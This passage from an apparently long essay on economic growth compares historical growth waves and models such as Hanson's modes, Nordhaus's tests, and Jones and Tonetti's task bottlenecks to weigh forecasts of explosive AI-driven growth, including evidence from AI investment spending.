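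For this reason, falling transport costs could hardly produce a blow-up by themselves. They do not show a clear growth break either, since ocean freight rates fell at much the same pace before and after 1870 and then rose for forty years. The cable is a stronger candidate for a singularity in the sense of a transformation, because it let news cross an ocean faster than any person or cargo for the first time. But it opened in 1866, a few years before the Second Industrial Revolution, and its main commercial effect did not surprise people. Two days after it opened, the New York Evening Post predicted that it would "tend to equalize prices", and Steinwender's figures show that it did.

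## What the two periods imply for growth driven by artificial intelligence

Forecasts of growth driven by AI range from an extra tenth of a percentage point a year to an economy that doubles every few weeks. Some of this disagreement is about computers, but much of it comes from different readings of economic history. Forecasters who see repeated jumps in the growth rate expect another, while those who see a single wave of fast growth expect at most one more.

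### Three ways to extend the past

Hanson expects another growth mode and estimates its speed by assuming that the next transition will resemble an earlier one. In his preferred three-mode fit, the industrial economy eventually doubles every 6.3 years. If the growth of animal brains before humans counts as the first mode, each earlier transition shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

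The four-exponential fit gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from 0.05 to 4 years. If the next jump is only as large as the Second Industrial Revolution, which this fit dates to 1903, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to about 4, which is growth of 19 percent a year. A jump like the one around 1730 would reduce it to a year, and one like the coming of farming to about three weeks. Hanson's most moderate forecast therefore depends on counting the Second Industrial Revolution as a separate step.

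Three or four past transitions are a tiny sample. Hanson's possible dates for the next one run from 1963 to 2162, and three of them had already passed when he wrote. He also tested both fits on data up to 1900. The four-exponential fit predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred fit predicted 22-fold. The actual figure in his data was 37-fold, so the four-exponential fit, which gives milder forecasts of future growth, was more accurate.

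Those who see one long acceleration expect AI to restart it. Coefficient Giving explains that after the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that an AI workforce could restore this link, because a richer economy can buy more computers without its people having more children. They consider whether growth could then become about ten times faster. Even if the link were restored, growth would take time to accelerate. Using Roodman's estimate of how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, an economy growing 3 percent a year would be about 60 years from a blow-up.

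If Gordon's account is the better guide, AI may bring another limited wave of productivity growth. A repeat of the American wave of 1922 to 1967 would leave output per worker about 70 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and growth would then return to its old rate.

### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus asks what would have to be true of an economy for better computers to make its growth run away. His model has two inputs. One is labor, which grows slowly or not at all, and the other is information capital, meaning computers and software that improve quickly. Output then grows as follows:

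growth of output = s × (growth of capital + growth of capital's productivity) + (1 − s) × growth of labor

Here s is capital's share of income. If s stays at a third, fast progress in computing adds only a third of its rate to economic growth, but if s rises toward 1, it adds nearly the full rate. The extra output also pays for more computers, which raises growth further.

Whether s rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labor with capital. When it is above 1 and capital gets cheaper, firms buy so much more that capital's share of income rises. When it is below 1, capital's share falls. In the standard formula, with σ for the elasticity,

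s ÷ (1 − s) is proportional to (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Effective capital is the number of machines multiplied by their productivity. At an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. The table shows the formula's results for an economy where capital initially receives a third of income.

| Effective capital per worker | Capital's share, elasticity 1.25 | Capital's share, elasticity 1 | Capital's share, elasticity 0.8 |
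|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 100 | 56% | 33% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 33,000 | 80% | 33% | 4% |

Nordhaus simulated the case of 1.25, holding labor constant and raising capital productivity by 10 percent a year. Growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The table gives a similar date, since effective capital growing by 15 percent a year (10 from better machines and 5 from more of them) takes about 74 years to grow 33,000-fold.

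Wage growth in the simulation also accelerates, reaching 200 percent a year in year 80, although workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Growth rates have no upper limit but are finite at every date, so this is the milder "Type I" explosion described by Aghion, Jones and Jones, not a blow-up in the strict sense.

### Six tests

Nordhaus derived several tests for an approaching singularity, which for this purpose he defines as growth above 20 percent a year. The table gives the results from his 2017 revision, which uses American data. Where a test was positive, he extended the trend to estimate when growth would reach 20 percent.

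| Test | Result | Time until singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About a century |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Over a century |
| Unmeasured computing gains appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | Negative | – |

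In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes a model in which growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. He counts four of its six predictions as rejected, and adds that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital below 1, which would remove the model's source of acceleration. But he also says that many other models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

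Trammell and Korinek agree that the elasticity is no higher than 1 today. They report that updating Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. It is harder to know whether AI will raise the elasticity, because estimates from past machines cannot show what happens when a machine can do a worker's whole job. Nordhaus illustrates this with an aircraft's crew. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

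### The tests applied to 1870–1973

American productivity growth would have passed Nordhaus's test for decades. In his figures, TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, so an economist who ran the test in 1955 could have reported half a century of acceleration just before growth slowed. Nordhaus warns that rising productivity growth is weak evidence on its own because it can have many causes, and the mid-century boom is a good example.

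Capital's share of income did not change as the model requires. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that it fell slightly during the boom, from 35 percent in 1950 to 33 percent in 1975. It then rose to 42 percent by 2023, while productivity grew more slowly. Nordhaus's series begins in 1948, so it does not cover the first eighty years. But economists have treated a roughly constant labor share as a basic fact of industrial growth since Nicholas Kaldor described it in 1957.

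Capital also did not rise ever faster relative to output. In American manufacturing, the ratio of capital to output rose for forty years while productivity grew slowly, then fell when productivity surged in the 1920s. This counts against Nordhaus's model, but perhaps not against every kind of singularity. Stanford researchers who track similar indicators have dropped this test because they expect output per unit of capital to keep rising once growth depends on capital alone.

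Electric motors can serve as a historical comparison for information capital. They drove most factory machinery by 1929, which shows that a new kind of capital can dominate its own field without dominating the economy. The test of industries that use the new technology would also have been positive, because growth sped up more in manufacturing industries that installed more electric motors.

The economy of 1870 to 1973 thus passed the tests for an important new technology but failed the test for capital replacing labor as a whole. Its growth came from machines that made workers more productive but still required labor.

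### Tasks that resist automation

Jones and Tonetti give the strongest argument against rapid growth. They treat production as a set of tasks that must all be done, so the scarcest task limits total output. Software can write a building's plans in a second, but the building can't be finished until electricians wire it.

They calculate how much richer a country would become if machines did some tasks in infinite quantity and nothing else changed:

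new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here c is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives the gain in output for two cases: software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and all cognitive work, which they assume is a third.

| Tasks automated without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
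|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

At the value Jones and Tonetti use, 0.3, unlimited thinking at no cost would make the country about a fifth richer, a smaller gain than the American wave produced. At 0.75, it would more than triple output, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that economists estimate from ordinary machines.

Some historical evidence supports this view. Nordhaus studied 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 on and found that people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest. The effect on growth was only about −0.1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth, however much the existing machines improved. But they measured past automation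 by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their March 2026 draft simulates two futures. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation starts at 4.2 percent a year in 2020, well above actual American growth, which suggests the economy has not followed that path so far.

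In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones also grants that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity had.

Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites a later version of the fast simulation that gives 13 percent growth by 2040, but expects at least 30 percent because automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

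### If AI automates research

Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for the usual reply to the weak-links argument, which is that AI can do research, including research on how to automate the remaining tasks, but growth in the model is still slow. The speed of growth depends mainly on how strongly better technology speeds up the search for further improvements.

Trammell and Korinek describe the search with a standard equation:

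growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β

R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If machines do the research, R grows with the economy and therefore with A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth explodes if λ is larger than β. This is the Aghion, Jones and Jones equation with φ = λ − β.

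One well-known estimate for the American economy as a whole puts the ratio of λ to β at only a third. In that case, automating research would not sustain even steady exponential growth without a growing population. Another estimate, which allows for the falling average ability of researchers as more people enter the field, puts the ratio at three fifths. But the ratio looks much higher in some industries, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. The semiconductor figure is probably too high, because it assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from progress elsewhere.

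AI could cause a surge in growth even without an explosion. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64, whereas the number of human researchers takes decades to double.

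AI already produces some research results. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for helping develop an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. But a result raises economic output only when somebody uses it. A new drug, for example, still needs trials and a factory.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add that progress in one field of research helps others and that higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti doubt that they will be, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

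Trammell and Korinek think that automating production would change growth more reliably than automating research alone. Suppose capital earns 33 percent of income and can accumulate, while labor and land earn the rest and cannot. Steady growth is then the growth of technology divided by 0.67, the share earned by labor and land, or 1.5 percent a year if technology improves by 1 percent. If machines could do all work and land earned 5 percent of income, the divisor would be 0.05, and the same improvement in technology would produce growth of 20 percent a year. Land held back the farming economies that Malthus described because it earned a large share of income. It would limit growth much less in a fully automated economy.

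### What AI investment implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use company spending to infer how much executives expect AI to raise productivity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. By June 2026, the forecast for the year was about $755 billion. That equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad or into warehouses. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

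The inference assumes that firms want capital in proportion to its productivity. If AI equipment lasts four years and spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the five firms had equipment worth 4 × $155 billion, or $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest about $2,450 billion from 2024 to 2027. That is enough to enlarge the stock 2.7-fold:

155 (one year's replacement at the old size) + 1,050 (new equipment) + 1,250 (three years' replacement at the new size) ≈ 2,450

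So the firms are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen by a factor of 2.7. Because the sector was about 3 percent of the economy, this increase alone adds only 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
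| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the investment data. The other two are based on an assumed 50 percent chance of a jump each year, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Even the first row reflects only what executives believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom may be a bubble, or that firms may be building to serve the same customers when only one firm can win them. If firms are investing in anticipation of later advances, the productivity gain so far would also be smaller.

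They compare the factor of 2.7 with the Second Industrial Revolution, when American GDP per head rose 2.4-fold between 1870 and 1920. But the American figure covers the whole economy over fifty years, and much of it came from extra capital and schooling. The GDP scenarios are a better comparison. In the scenario without further jumps, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth until 2030. The American wave added 1.4 points a year to TFP growth and lasted fifty years.

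### Measured productivity and the electrification lag

The productivity statistics do not yet show an AI boom. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which builds on Nordhaus's tests, rated 12 indicators in July 2026. Six were neutral, including the growth of output, TFP and labor productivity. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation, including interest rates and electricity generation. Two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. The "strong" rating is generous because the method compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so the continuation of an older upward trend can qualify.

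AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth of American GDP in the year to the end of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. A data center counts toward GDP when a company builds it, regardless of how much its users later gain from it. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study in which language models had so far brought only modest productivity gains.

Optimists can answer with David's account of electrification, in which factories took about forty years to turn electric power into a productivity surge. AI investment took off only in 2024, when spending on all information-processing equipment was still under 2 percent of American GDP. If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, its effect should still be weak in 2026. But the effect would also be weak in 2026 if it were going to stay weak, so the comparison cannot show that a surge is coming.

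AI also differs from electrification in ways that could make the lag shorter. Electric drive delivered its full benefit only in new or rebuilt factories. AI equipment lasts about four years, and a firm can start using a better model without rebuilding its workplace. Firms may still take years to learn how to reorganize the work, as factories did.

The larger difference is that AI may speed up AI research, whereas electric motors did not invent better motors. If it does, its abilities may improve faster than firms can reorganize around any one version. A machine that does a whole job also requires less reorganization than one that helps with part of it. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth that takes off through research may do so with very little warning in the economic data. Nordhaus's tests gave a false alarm in the 1950s, when productivity growth was rising, but they might not detect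 a takeoff through research until it was under way.
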